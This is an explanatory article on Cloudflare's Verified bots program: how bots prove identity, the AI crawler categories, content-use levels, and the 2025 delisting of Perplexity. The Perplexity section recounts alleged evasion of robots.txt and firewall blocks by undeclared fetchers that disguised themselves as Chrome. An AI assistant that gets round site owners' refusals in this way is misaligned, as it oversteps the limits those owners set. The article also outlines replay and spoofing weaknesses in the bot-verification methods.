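# Cloudflare's Verified Bots Program and Its Categories for AI Crawlers

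## What a Verified bot is and what its operator must prove

Cloudflare is an American company whose network sits between websites and their visitors. Through its Verified bots program, Cloudflare checks who operates an automated visitor, or bot, and how it behaves, then lists the bots that pass in a public directory. Website owners can then write rules that treat listed bots differently from unknown ones. The directory contains search enge crawlers, services that check whether a site is up, tools that make link previews for messaging apps, and AI companies' crawlers and assistants.

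A bot is software that requests web pages without a person loading each one. A crawler is a bot that collects many pages by following the links on each page it fetches. Search engines use crawlers to build their indexes, and AI companies use them to gather much of their training text.

A request for a web page normally includes a user agent, a line of text that names the program making the request. Google's search crawler sends one containing the word "Googlebot", but any program can send the same text, so a site owner who allows every visitor with that name also lets in impostors. A crawler can also send the user agent of an ordinary Chrome browser, which makes it look like a human visitor if the site checks only the user agent.

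Site owners use robots.txt, a public file at a fixed address on the site, to state which crawlers may fetch which pages. A crawler follows these rules only if its operator has programmed it to read the file and comply. Otherwise, the site's server will still send it the pages.

Enforcing rules against a bot requires a machine that can intercept its requests. When a site joins Cloudflare, its domain name directs visitors first to Cloudflare's computers, which pass each request on, test whether the visitor is human, or refuse the request. A refused request never reaches the site's own server. In *Your site, your rules*, the 1 July 2026 post that announced Cloudflare's current approach, Lee and Becker write that more than 20% of web domains are behind the network. An operator that loses Cloudflare's trust loses it across all of those domains, which Lee and Becker call "a deterrent with teeth".

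### The two tests

*Verified bots*, a page of Cloudflare's technical documentation, currently defines a Verified bot as one that Cloudflare has confirmed to be transparent about its identity and what it does. The bot must pass two tests.

To pass the identity test, a bot must identify itself honestly and "deterministically", meaning that a yes-or-no check can confirm who it is, without a statistical guess based on its behavior. Cloudflare accepts a cryptographic signature, a published list of IP addresses together with a stable user agent, or reverse DNS.

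To pass the behaviour test, a bot must not abuse its access. It must obey robots.txt and keep to reasonable request rates, and Cloudflare must not have observed it evading site owners' preferences or attacking sites.

An operator can prove its identity on the day it applies, but good behaviour is harder to prove. Part of that test requires only that nobody has observed the bot misbehaving, so a crawler with no history passes that part automatically. Cloudflare has acknowledged this gap. In *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026), published on 16 October, it introduced a system that keeps checking whether Verified bots honour robots.txt and slow down when a site returns HTTP 429, "Too Many Requests". *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* (Rijo, 2026) describes the output as a "trust band", a range that shows how consistently a bot has respected sites'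 preferences over time. The system was already running inside the company. Cloudflare plans to publish the bands and later to let customers choose how low a bot may fall before they treat it differently, but it had set no date.

Rijo also divides the standard into three parts instead of two. An operator must identify its bot truthfully and by a secure method, keep the bot to its declared activities, and refrain from abuse. The second part is about honesty, but Cloudflare can check it only by watching traffic, since a signature can't show whether a bot keeps to those activities.

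### Verified does not mean useful, approved or allowed

The word "Verified" invites people to read more into it than Cloudflare puts there.

Verified status does not mean that Cloudflare judges a bot useful. An older policy required bots to have a purpose "benign or helpful" to site owners and users, but neither of the two current tests includes that requirement, so a crawler that brings a site no visitors or money can pass both.

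Cloudflare verifies bots without involving site owners, so the Verified label does not mean that owners have approved a bot or even heard of it.

Until 1 July 2026, Verified status was mostly enough to get a bot into a site. Lee and Becker write that Cloudflare allowed all Verified bots by default, both in Bot Fight Mode, its basic tool against unwanted automated traffic, and in the rule templates for its largest customers. Since that date, Cloudflare has still blocked unverified bots by default, but Verified status only makes a bot *allowable*. The bot gets in if the site also allows its category, such as search or AI training. A site that blocks search therefore turns away a Verified search crawler, though the crawler remains Verified. Cloudflare confirms in its documentation of the blocking controls that an owner who blocks one kind of AI behaviour also blocks the Verified bots with that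 behaviour.

This is a bigger change than the wording suggests. Under the old rule, Cloudflare's decision to verify a crawler was in effect a decision to admit it to every site whose owner had left the settings alone. Now the company vouches for identity and conduct, and the site's settings decide about purpose. (Cloudflare still chooses the settings that a new site starts with, so its influence has not gone away.)

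### Proving identity with a signature

Cloudflare's preferred proof is Web Bot Auth, a method in which the bot signs each request. The operator generates a pair of keys with the Ed25519 algorithm, keeps the private key, and publishes the public key on its website. The operator's software uses the private key to turn a message into a signature, a string of characters that is valid only for that message. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot use the key to make new ones.

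Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, in the version of 27 August 2026, requires the operator to publish its public key in a small directory at a fixed path on its own site and give Cloudflare the address. The operator must also sign the directory, because otherwise a stranger could copy it to another site and try to register as that operator.

Each request then carries three extra headers, which are lines of information sent with it. One gives the address of the key directory. Another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, a fingerprint of the key, the time of signing, an expiry time and a tag that marks the message as Web Bot Auth. The third holds the signature. Cloudflare recommends that operators sign at least the domain they are contacting, and it requires the signature to cover the address of the key directory as well.

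In Cloudflare's *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025) the company describes what happens when such a request arrives:

1. Cloudflare looks for the three headers.
2. It checks that the key's fingerprint matches a key it already knows.
3. It compares the expiry time with the clock, and the check fails if the time has passed.
4. It checks the tag.
5. From the request as it arrived, it rebuilds the exact text that the operator should have signed.
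6. It tests the signature against that text with the registered public key.

If the signature is valid, Cloudflare treats the request as the operator's and applies the site's rules for that operator. Because the signature covers the domain, a dishonest site can't save the signature from a crawler's visit and reuse it on someone else's site. At the fifth step, the rebuilt text would contain a different domain, so the check would fail.

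A valid signature proves that the sender could use the private key, regardless of which machine or address the request came from. The user agent also matters less. The sample in Cloudflare's 2025 post, for example, is a signed request from its URL-scanning service with an ordinary Chrome user agent. The signature doesn't show what the operator will do with the page.

A thief who steals the private key can pass as the bot until the operator replaces the key. Even without the key, an attacker can capture a signed request and send it again, which is called a replay attack. The usual defence is a nonce, a number that can be used only once. Cloudflare recommends including one but does not check it. It relies instead on short expiry times, and suggests that a minute is often enough. The sample request in its documentation stays valid for an hour, and its signature covers only the domain and the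 key directory, so an attacker who copied the signature could use it for any page on the domain until it expired.

Cloudflare also rejects an honest operator's signature if the directory's address lacks quotation marks or is in a form that later drafts of the specification introduced. The specification is still changing. Meunier and Major (2026) published a new draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, in September through the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes the internet's technical standards. An operator who follows the newest draft exactly may have to adjust the signature's format for Cloudflare.

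According to the 2025 post, when a bot's signature fails, Cloudflare falls back on its older ways of identifying bots, so the failure does not by itself mean that Cloudflare will refuse the bot. The company wrote that it would tighten this as the system matured.

### Proving identity with addresses

Both older proofs start from the IP address, the number the network uses to deliver the reply. It is much harder to fake than a user agent, because a sender who gives a false address never receives the page.

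Cloudflare's *IP validation*, last updated on 31 August 2026, covers both. With a public IP list, the operator posts a file of the addresses its bot uses, and Cloudflare fetches the file and checks requests against it. The list must be fixed and limited, and the operator must be the only user of those addresses. The operator must also supply a pattern that matches the bot's user agent. An address match shows that the request came from a machine the operator claims.

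The proof therefore works only if the operator alone controls the listed addresses and keeps the list current. If the operator rents addresses that it shares with other customers of its hosting company, any of them can copy the user agent and pass as the bot. An attacker who breaks into a listed machine can do the same. If the operator moves to new machines and forgets to update the file, its real crawler fails the check.

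An operator that uses reverse DNS doesn't have to keep a list of its bot's IP addresses. DNS normally turns a domain name into an address, and a reverse lookup turns an address into a name. The operator tells Cloudflare which domain its bot comes from. Cloudflare then collects the addresses that have sent requests with the bot's user agent, looks up the name for each, and stores the address as valid if the name belongs to that domain.

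A reverse DNS match shows that whoever controls the address has labelled it with the operator's domain. It doesn't prove that the operator controls the address, because the holder of a block of addresses writes its reverse records and can enter a name that belongs to someone else. The usual safeguard is a second, forward lookup from the name back to the address, which only the domain's real owner can make match. Cloudflare's documentation mentions only the reverse lookup. A legitimate bot will fail the check if its records are missing or wrong.

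Both methods use the user agent to tell which bot the sender claims to be, so Cloudflare rejects patterns that are too common to identify a single bot. Its list of generic names includes "Google Chrome", "Safari" and "python-requests", the default name of a popular programming tool.

### The application

Operators apply through a form in Cloudflare's dashboard. The current form, which Laxman described in *BotBase for Operators* on 28 August 2026, asks what the bot does, how it uses the content it reads, whether the applicant runs the bot for itself or for others, and how the bot proves its identity.

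Until then, Cloudflare employees had checked every application by hand against an internal rubric. Yearly submissions had grown about sevenfold since 2023, and Cloudflare moved the routine checks to software. The software checks whether the bot duplicates one already in the directory and whether the user-agent pattern is specific enough. It also tests the claimed proof by fetching the IP list, confirming the reverse DNS or validating the signature. A bot that passes can enter the directory right away. The software sends doubtful cases to a person, along with the reason it flagged them.

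All three checks that Laxman names concern identity, so a quick acceptance is good evidence of who runs a crawler but weak evidence of how it will behave.

Applicants can track their submission, cancel it while it awaits review, and edit it afterwards, for example when the IP list moves to a new address. Cloudflare's own accounts conflict on whether the dashboard shows applicants why they were rejected. Laxman writes that it gives the reason and the steps to fix the problem. In its documentation as of October 2026, Cloudflare tells applicants that the dashboard does not show the reason and refers them to customer support.

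### Which of the older criteria still stand

Many guides to the program still repeat requirements from the version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* in place in April 2024. By November 2025, a later version had added a speed limit and put scrapers on the list of barred services. The 2026 documentation keeps some of this but omits much of it.

| Subject | Policy of 2024 and 2025 | Documentation of 2026 |
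|---|---|---|
| Traffic | More than 1,000 requests a day, across several domains | No minimum |
| User agent | At least five characters, no special characters, different from every other verified service | A specific, non-generic pattern for the address-based proofs; optional with a signature in the 2025 and August 2026 instructions |
| Purpose | Benign or helpful; no scalping, credential-stuffing or excessive scraping | Must match what the operator disclosed |
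| robots.txt | Check it when crawling a whole site | Obey it, along with other crawl directives |
| Speed | One request per second (2025 version) | "Reasonable" rates |
| Proof of identity | IP list, reverse DNS or, in 2024, a network number belonging to the operator | Signature, IP list or reverse DNS |

Cloudflare set the traffic minimum because it needed enough requests to find the bot in its sampled data. Verification by signature or published list doesn't require such a sample. Reverse DNS still does to some extent, since Cloudflare can only look up addresses it has seen.

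The purpose rule changed the most. In 2024 Cloudflare gave price scraping of direct competitors as an example of an invalid use. In 2026 it lists price scraping among the behaviours it uses to classify tracked bots. This doesn't show that Cloudflare has verified any price scraper, but it fits the general move from judging a bot's purpose to checking that the operator has stated it truthfully.

### Grounds for removal

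The list of breaches has survived unchanged from the old policy. If an operator breaches any of the validation requirements, Cloudflare writes, it will remove the service from its "global allowlist" (a phrase left over from the time when Verified meant allowed). It gives six examples:

- The operator adds IP addresses that other services also use.
- An attacker breaches the service's addresses.
- The operator leaves vulnerabilities in the service unpatched.
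- The operator adds a block of addresses that it did not mention when it joined.
- The disclosed purpose does not match the traffic.
- An AI crawler ignores the crawl-delay directive in robots.txt.

Most of these rules protect the proof of identity, and some apply even when the operator has no bad intent. If an attacker takes over an operator's machines, their addresses no longer show who is sending the requests, so keeping the label would be false.

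Mismatch of purpose includes registering a crawler as a site-monitoring tool and then using it to copy whole archives. In milder cases, Cloudflare reserves the right to move a bot to another category instead, when public documentation and observed behaviour differ from what the operator wrote in the form.

The crawl-delay line in robots.txt sets how many seconds a crawler should wait between requests. A crawler that obeys a delay of 10 seconds makes at most 8,640 requests a day. Crawl-delay is not part of the published robots.txt standard, and only some crawlers read it. Cloudflare is therefore stricter than the standard, but only towards AI crawlers, which its older categories define as those that collect material for training models.

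On 1 July 2026, Lee and Becker added that a bot will also lose its Verified status if it abuses a site's stated limits on how it may reuse content. Under the 2024 policy, Cloudflare could also delist a bot simply for sending no traffic for a while, and it restored the bot once it came back and passed validation again.

### An example

Suppose a small company builds a search engine and applies in October 2026 for its crawler, FennelBot. It publishes a file with sixteen IP addresses that nobody else uses, sends a distinctive user agent, and declares that the bot crawls for search. Cloudflare's software fetches the file, finds no duplicate and accepts the bot. FennelBot can now crawl sites that allow search bots, but sites that block them still block it, because verification doesn't guarantee access.

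In December the company rents two hundred more addresses from a cloud provider to crawl faster, without telling Cloudflare. If it leaves them out of the file, requests from the new machines won't match any listed address. Cloudflare will treat them as coming from an unverified bot using FennelBot's name and block them by default, while the sixteen original machines keep crawling as before.

If the company adds the new addresses to the file without telling Cloudflare, the outcome is worse for the company. The new machines may well pass at first, because Cloudflare reads the file directly. But adding a block of addresses that the company did not mention when it joined is one of the listed breaches, and if other customers of the cloud provider share those addresses, that is another. The penalty applies to the whole service, so FennelBot also loses its label on the sixteen addresses it originally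 declared, and with it the default access to sites that allow search.

The company could have avoided this by updating its submission before it started using the machines. It could instead have registered a key and signed its requests, which would have let Cloudflare recognise FennelBot from any address.

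## How Cloudflare sorts AI crawlers by purpose

Since July 2026, a Verified bot can access a site only if the site allows its category, so how Cloudflare defines the categories strongly affects which bots get access. Cloudflare had one AI category in 2023 and three by the end of 2024, and it introduced a different scheme on 1 July 2026.

### The legacy categories

In 2023 Cloudflare divided its Verified bots into groups that customers could name in firewall rules. Tatoris and Klimek listed ten groups in *Easily manage AI crawlers with our new bot categories*, including Search Engine Crawler, Page Preview and AI Crawler. In one of their examples, a writer wants search engines to index her work but doesn't want AI services to reproduce it. With a separate AI category, she could block AI crawlers and still admit search engine crawlers.

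They also pointed out that AI crawlers use the same techniques as search crawlers. Both read a page, collect its text and follow its links. They differ in whether the operator then uses the text to build an index or to train a model. So from the start, Cloudflare defined its AI category by how operators use the text, which it can't observe.

In 2024 OpenAI announced a prototype search product and introduced three bots with separate purposes. Cloudflare responded by adding three categories, which Lee's August 2025 post *The age of agents* identifies as AI Search, AI Assistant and Archiver. OpenAI's bots needed only two of them, because its training crawler already fitted the AI Crawler category. Archiver is for bots that save snapshots of websites as a historical record, such as the Internet Archive's, which Cloudflare's older documentation page *Verified Bot Categories* had put under academic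 research.

Cloudflare still publishes definitions of the three AI labels:

- AI Crawler: "Crawls websites for content that is used for training AI models."
- AI Search: "Powers AI-driven search experiences."
- AI Assistant: "Automated AI bot driven by user action."

Each of these definitions uses a different criterion. The AI Crawler definition depends on what the operator does with the text, the AI Search definition on the product, and the AI Assistant definition on what triggers the bot. A bot that runs a live search because someone asked a chatbot a question meets two of them, but the scheme allowed each bot only one label.

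### Search, Agent and Training

The scheme of July 2026 sorts bots by behaviour. There are eleven behaviours, most of which have little to do with AI, such as uptime monitoring and checking where advertisements appear. The documentation defines the three that concern AI roughly as follows:

- Search: the bot collects pages for a search index or a RAG database.
- Agent: the bot visits a page for a person who directs it.
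- Training: the bot collects pages to train a model or fine-tune an existing one.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up stored passages and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. The passages don't change the model itself.

Customers had been able to block AI crawlers with a single click since July 2024, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* (2026). Now every customer, including non-paying ones, has a separate setting for each of the three behaviours. Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic* lists three options: blocking on all pages, blocking only on pages that display ads, or not blocking.

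Three questions separate the behaviours, and OpenAI's bots supply an example of each.

| Behaviour | Closest legacy label | Does the operator store the page? | Does a model absorb it? | Is a person waiting? | OpenAI's bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | AI Search or Search Engine Crawler | Yes, in an index or database | No | No | OAI-SearchBot |
| Agent | AI Assistant | Not necessarily | No | Often | ChatGPT-User |
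| Training | AI Crawler | Yes, as training data | Yes | No | GPTBot |

Training matters to site owners because it is hard to undo. A search company can delete a page from its index the day the owner asks, but training adjusts the numbers inside a model, and there is no comparably simple way to remove one page's influence.

Lee and Becker say Cloudflare stopped separating AI search from ordinary search because any cutoff for what counts as "AI" would soon be out of date. Google once used AI to sort its results and now answers questions directly on the results page, and other search companies are going the same way. Cloudflare therefore puts new search crawlers under Search and keeps the AI Search label only so that customers' existing rules keep working.

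Some site owners would welcome a link in a list of results but not an AI-written answer that makes the visit unnecessary. The merged Search setting can't separate the two, but Content Signals, Cloudflare's vocabulary for stating preferences in robots.txt, can. Its "search" signal covers links and short excerpts but excludes AI-generated summaries, which belong to a different signal, "ai-input". "Search" therefore covers more in Cloudflare's blocking controls than in its robots.txt vocabulary. The robots.txt file that Cloudflare manages for customers sets search to yes and training to no. It leaves out ai-input, and under the policy that omission neither grants nor restricts permission.

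The other big change is that one bot can carry several labels. If an operator uses the same crawler for a search index and for training, Cloudflare now records both behaviours, whereas the old scheme allowed only one. In the directory's data, a list called "categories" is replacing the single "category" field, according to Cloudflare's *Bots*, a reference page for programmers who download that data. Lee and Becker would still prefer operators to run a separate crawler for each purpose, so that site owners can see what each one is for and refuse one without losing the others.

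### One firewall rule and three OpenAI bots

Take a news site that wants to appear in ChatGPT's search results but doesn't want OpenAI to train on its articles. Under the legacy scheme, its owner writes a firewall rule with the action "Block" and this condition:

```
(cf.verified_bot_category eq "AI Crawler")
```

When GPTBot requests an article, Cloudflare verifies the bot's identity, checks its category against the rule and blocks the request because they match. Cloudflare's *Bot reference* of April 2026 lists OAI-SearchBot under AI Search and ChatGPT-User under AI Assistant, so the rule matches neither, and their requests go on to any other rules the site has. The rule also blocks the training crawlers of Anthropic, Meta and ByteDance. It doesn't block a program that only copies GPTBot's user agent, because only Verified bots have a category. To stop such programs, the site depends on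 Cloudflare's default block on unverified bots.

Under the current scheme, the owner doesn't need a rule. She sets Training to "block" and leaves Search and Agent open, and OpenAI's three bots are treated as before. The results can differ for a crawler that gathers pages for both search and training. If Cloudflare filed that crawler under search, the legacy rule doesn't block it, but the Training setting can.

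Site owners who want finer rules still need the old labels, because Cloudflare's custom firewall rules have no fields for the new behaviours. However, the documentation's examples for those labels are outdated. It still lists "Google Bard", a chatbot that Google renamed in 2024, under AI Crawler.

### Common Crawl

Common Crawl fits neither scheme well. It is a non-profit that copies large parts of the web with a crawler called CCBot. Common Crawl's *CCBot* describes the result as an open repository that anyone can use. Some users train AI models on it, so Known Agents' *What is CCBot?*, an entry in an independent directory of bots, classes the crawler as an AI data scraper.

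Cloudflare's documentation classifies Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, inconsistently. The *Verified bots* page, updated on 1 July 2026, gives Common Crawl as an example of an Archiver, while the *Bot reference* lists CCBot as an AI Crawler. The robots.txt file that Cloudflare manages for customers disallows CCBot, along with GPTBot and other training crawlers.

The news site's rule stops CCBot if Cloudflare classifies it as an AI Crawler. If Cloudflare classifies it as an Archiver instead, CCBot collects the articles and publishes them, and OpenAI or anyone else can download the copies without sending a crawler to the site.

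The new scheme doesn't settle whether Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, counts as Training, since none of the eleven behaviours is archiving. Common Crawl stores pages but leaves the training to others, so CCBot fits the category only if Training includes the eventual use of the text. Many site owners seem to take that view. Elbeyoglu (2026), in *AI Bot Traffic by Country*, compared how often sites refused requests from thirteen bots in October 2026, leaving out six countries with anomalous data. CCBot had the highest rate, at 51.1%. For owners who want to keep CCBot out, blocking it by name is safer than relying on its category.

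### What a bot may keep and republish

Behaviour labels describe why a bot came, but an owner may care more about what happens to the page afterwards. In July 2026 Cloudflare added a second scale for this, which it calls content use. It has three levels:

- Immediate: the bot may interact with the page but may not store or reuse anything.
- Reference: the operator may index the page, quote excerpts and link back. This is the default.
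- Full: the operator may summarise and reproduce the page.

Cloudflare is building controls that will let customers of its paid Bot Management service combine the two scales. For example, a site owner could admit all search bots, but only up to the reference level.

Any owner can already state the preference in robots.txt, through a field called "use" that Cloudflare is testing as an addition to Content Signals. The managed file now contains this line:

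```
Content-Signal: search=yes,ai-train=no,use=reference
```

The line is a request, like the rest of robots.txt. *Content Signals*, a guide by the software vendor Lumar, reports that millions of sites publish the signals and that no crawler has committed to honouring them. PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026) reports that John Mueller, who advises site owners for Google's search team, said in July that the signals have no effect on any crawler or language model. Cloudflare's leverage is that it can remove the Verified label from a bot that abuses the signals.

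Cloudflare also has one fixed rule, which Lee and Becker state as "bots that reproduce in full cannot have the Verified status". They don't define when a long summary becomes reproduction, which makes AI assistants hard to classify. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what a restaurant critic thought of a new place, and the assistant fetches the review, summarises it in four sentences and discards the page. The behaviour is clearly Agent, since a person is waiting and no model is trained on the text. The content-use level is much less clear. The assistant stores nothing, which points to immediate, but it summarises, which belongs to full. The scale combines how much the operator keeps with how much it shows to others, although the two can vary independently.

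Cloudflare's documentation still lists DuckAssistBot, which fetches pages for DuckDuckGo's AI answers, as an example of a Verified AI Assistant. Evidently, then, Cloudflare doesn't treat every bot at the full level as ineligible, which would exclude most assistants that summarise pages. The rule more likely targets bots that republish whole pages. But that should exclude Common Crawl, which gives away complete copies, and the documentation lists it as an example too. Either Cloudflare makes an exception for archives or it hasn't updated its examples.

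The restaurant critic's newspaper worries mainly that the reader got the verdict without visiting its site, which the Agent label doesn't indicate. Site owners appear to feel strongly about this. In Elbeyoglu's October data, again excluding the six countries, sites refused 34.9% of requests from bots that fetch pages for a user, compared with 18.1% from training crawlers. Some of the refused requests may have come from impostors, because bots in the data are identified by user agent.

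Blocking the Agent category wouldn't necessarily protect the review, either. If the newspaper still allows Search, the chatbot may be able to answer from a copy its search crawler stored last week.

### Who assigns the labels

A bot's operator makes the initial classification. On the form that Laxman described in August 2026, the operator selects every behaviour that applies, declares a content-use level, and states whether the bot's access is direct or intermediary. Access is direct if the operator alone sends the bot's requests. An intermediary is a platform whose users decide what to fetch; Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classifies OpenAI's browser-using agent as an intermediary. Cloudflare can change the classification before accepting the bot, and the operator can see the changes. Cloudflare can also reclassify a bot later based on public documentation and observed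 behaviour.

Documentation is a weak check because the operator also writes it and can change it. PPC Land reports that on 9 December 2025 OpenAI removed the wording about training from its description of OAI-SearchBot and widened its description of ChatGPT-User to cover requests from customised versions of ChatGPT. Neither edit required a change in the bots' names or traffic, so a site owner who watched only the server logs could have missed both.

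A bot's observed behaviour is better evidence for some labels than for others. An assistant fetches individual pages as people ask questions, while a crawler follows links through a site. *How OpenAI became the majority player*, based on traffic at Akamai, another large network company, describes GPTBot's traffic as steady and predictable and ChatGPT-User's as a response to requests from users and apps. A bot labelled as an assistant would therefore look mislabelled if it copied an entire archive overnight.

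Cloudflare can't use traffic to tell Search crawlers from Training crawlers in the same way. Tatoris and Klimek observed in 2023 that the two kinds do the same things on a site. Nobody outside OpenAI can see what happens to an article after OAI-SearchBot collects it, so a site owner who blocks GPTBot but admits OAI-SearchBot has to trust OpenAI not to train on the articles the search crawler fetches. Laxman writes that Cloudflare checks an operator's declared content use against the preference in a site's robots.txt, but this check doesn't show whether the operator uses the content as declared.

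A site owner could test for misuse by showing an invented sentence only to one search crawler, then trying to get the operator's models to repeat it. If they did, that would be strong evidence of misuse, but a failed attempt would mean little, since models don't repeat most of what they train on.

Outsiders can't see how operators use the content they crawl, which makes the labels least reliable on the distinction that matters most to many publishers. The labels still have some value, because a site that refuses every request from GPTBot gives OpenAI nothing through GPTBot, whatever OpenAI intended. And if a leaked document or a lawsuit contradicts an operator's public declaration, the operator could lose its Verified status.

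### Traffic by purpose

Cloudflare also publishes traffic statistics by purpose, which depend on what operators declare. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that training accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. Mixed-use crawlers, which combine purposes, made more than 36%. These percentages are shares of requests from crawlers that Cloudflare identifies by purpose.

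Elbeyoglu took figures for October 2026 from Radar, Cloudflare's public statistics service. They are shares of requests from AI bots, a group in which Radar includes Googlebot and Bingbot:

| Purpose | Share of AI-bot requests, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training | 43.6% |
| Mixed | 39.3% |
| Search | 11.6% |
| Fetching a page for a user | 3.9% |
| No purpose published | 1.5% |

Bots of every kind, including those unrelated to AI, made 39.3% of the requests Cloudflare served that month. This figure equals the mixed share only by coincidence, as none of the shares above is a share of all web traffic.

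The two sets of figures may have different denominators, so they don't establish that training's share fell from 52% to 43.6%. Older figures differ widely. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* put training at nearly 80% of AI bot activity in 2025, while Weiss and colleagues give 22% of crawler requests for the spring of that year. The most likely explanation is that the two counts covered different sets of crawlers.

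Comparisons within Elbeyoglu's data are safer. Search crawling rose from 3.4% of AI-bot requests in February 2026 to 11.6% in October. Over the same period, GPTBot's share fell from 12.7% to 5.5%, while OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User together rose from 23% to 51% of OpenAI's requests. Blocking only GPTBot therefore turned away a much smaller share of OpenAI's traffic in October than in February.

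## The removal of Perplexity and the status of user-directed agents

Perplexity is an American company whose service answers questions in prose and links to the pages it used. It declares two bots: PerplexityBot, which collects pages for search, and Perplexity-User, which fetches pages when needed to answer a user's question. In August 2025 Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and accused it of hiding its identity when fetching pages. The case raised the question of whether an assistant that opens a page for one person must obey robots.txt as a crawler does. Cloudflare's rules still don't settle this.

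### The investigation

Corral, Singhal and colleagues report in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that the case began with complaints from Cloudflare customers. These customers had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and written firewall rules naming both of its declared bots, but they said Perplexity could still access their content. Cloudflare confirmed that its network was blocking the declared bots on the pages in question, so a faulty rule couldn't explain the complaints.

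The investigators then bought several new domains. No search engine had indexed them, and nothing public pointed to them. Each had a robots.txt file that disallowed all bots from the whole site, and firewall rules that blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When the investigators asked Perplexity about these domains, it gave detailed answers about their content.

Cloudflare explained that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bot, other software requested the page, posing as an ordinary Chrome browser and using addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare counted 3–6 million of these undeclared requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20–25 million a day from Perplexity-User. Undeclared requests therefore made up between a tenth and a quarter of the combined total. Where Cloudflare managed to block the undeclared crawler as well, Perplexity still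 answered, but from other sources and in less detail. This supports the view that the earlier details had come from the blocked pages.

For comparison, the investigators ran the same test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt, which disallowed it, and stopped. The investigators then removed the disallow line and served it a block page instead. It stopped again, and no other visitor followed.

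Nothing linked to the test domains, so Perplexity presumably learned of them from the investigators' questions. The experiment therefore recorded fetches made for a user rather than by a crawler following links, although the post calls the behaviour "stealth crawling" throughout. Much of the later argument depends on this difference.

### What delisting changed

Corral and colleagues wrote that crawlers should be transparent, serve a clear purpose and follow a site's directives, and that Perplexity's behaviour was incompatible with these principles. They also cited RFC 9309, the standard for robots.txt. According to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Delists And Blocks Perplexity From Crawling Websites*, Perplexity broke the program's rules by ignoring robots.txt and using undeclared IP addresses.

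The robots.txt charge was the weaker of the two. Cloudflare's policy at the time was that bots should check the file when crawling a whole site, and an assistant that opens one page for one person arguably isn't doing that. The other charge was that a Verified bot's operator had come back disguised as a Chrome user, which no reading of the policy allowed.

In 2025, most sites still admitted verified bots by default, and Perplexity's declared bots lost that access when Cloudflare delisted them. Delisting did not affect Perplexity's undeclared software, which had never been verified. Cloudflare instead updated its managed rule against AI crawlers, which is also available to free customers, with patterns that match this software. Paid bot management customers who already had a blocking rule did not need to change anything, because the system had already been scoring the traffic as automated.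 Search Engine Journal advised site owners who wanted visits from Perplexity to check whether Cloudflare was now blocking them.

Cloudflare penalized Perplexity for its undeclared crawling by removing the verified label from its declared bots, which sent at least three times as much traffic. The deterrent has to work this way because an operator can lose the label only on bots it has declared.

### Perplexity's reply

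Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) offers two defences. One, based on principle, is that a crawler visits millions of pages whether or not anyone has asked for them, while an assistant opens a page because a person wants something from it. Perplexity writes that it uses the page immediately and neither stores it nor trains on it. It adds that Google also has "user-triggered fetchers", which put the user's request ahead of robots.txt.

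Perplexity also disputes the facts. It says the 3–6 million daily requests came from Browserbase, which rents out cloud browsers, and that Cloudflare mistook them for Perplexity's. Perplexity admits to using Browserbase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, which would be at most 1.5% of the disputed traffic. It also says Cloudflare obscured its methods and declined to answer questions. Dataconomy's *Cloudflare accuses Perplexity of evading anti-bot rules* (2025) reports a less careful earlier statement, an email in which a Perplexity spokesperson said the bot Cloudflare identified wasn't Perplexity's.

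The published evidence bears on some of the premises and leaves others untouched.

| Premise | Who relies on it | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The sites had refused Perplexity | Cloudflare | Cloudflare set up the refusals itself on the test domains |
| Perplexity got the content anyway | Cloudflare | Its answers described pages that no search engine had indexed |
| The 3–6 million requests a day were Perplexity's | Cloudflare | Cloudflare published a total, but no logs or detailed method |
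| A person's question prompted each fetch | Perplexity | Fits the test domains; nobody has published data on the rest |
| Perplexity doesn't store the pages or train on them | Perplexity | None; outsiders can't observe it |
| robots.txt doesn't bind a fetch made for a user | Perplexity | A dispute about norms, which no measurement can settle |

Even if Perplexity is right that robots.txt is for crawlers, that argument doesn't cover firewall rules. An owner who blocks Perplexity-User by name has refused the kind of visit Perplexity defends, and the user's wishes don't explain why a different-looking visitor should then collect the page. Perplexity says the visitor wasn't its own, but this is hard to sustain for the test domains, because its service had their content. Browserbase may have fetched those pages for Perplexity, as part of the 45,000 requests, but then Perplexity was using a contractor's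 browser to reach pages closed to its own bot.

Perplexity's objection to Cloudflare's request count is much stronger. Cloudflare says it recognised the crawler by a fingerprint built from machine learning and network signals. If the visits to the test domains came through Browserbase, a fingerprint based on them could also match traffic from Browserbase's other customers, and the total would be far too high. Cloudflare has published nothing that rules this out.

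No outside group appears to have repeated the 2025 experiment. Nieman Lab's *Perplexity is a bullshit machine* quotes a 2024 WIRED analysis that found similar conduct. WIRED's reporters saw a machine "almost certainly operated by Perplexity" visiting areas of WIRED's site that were closed to bots. The developer Robb Knight separately reached a similar conclusion. Both findings make Cloudflare's account more believable, but they don't help verify the number of requests.

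*FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise AI agents that operate real browsers, found that a browser's technical traits are a poor guide when several agents share the same browser, which is the situation Perplexity described. How an agent types, scrolls and moves the mouse was a much better guide. Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of the seven such agents the study tried it on. This gives some support to Perplexity's claim that Cloudflare's systems were "fundamentally inadequate" for telling assistants from threats, though missing an agent is a different mistake from attributing one to the wrong company.

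### Whether Perplexity is Verified now

Cloudflare announced the delisting but appears not to have announced a relisting, and its own pages give mixed evidence of whether one occurred. Its July 2026 documentation gives Perplexity-User as an example of an AI Assistant, but this is weak evidence because the same list still includes Google Bard. Its April 2026 table of crawlers includes both of Perplexity's bots, but Cloudflare calls the table a selection and refers readers to the public directory for Verified bots.

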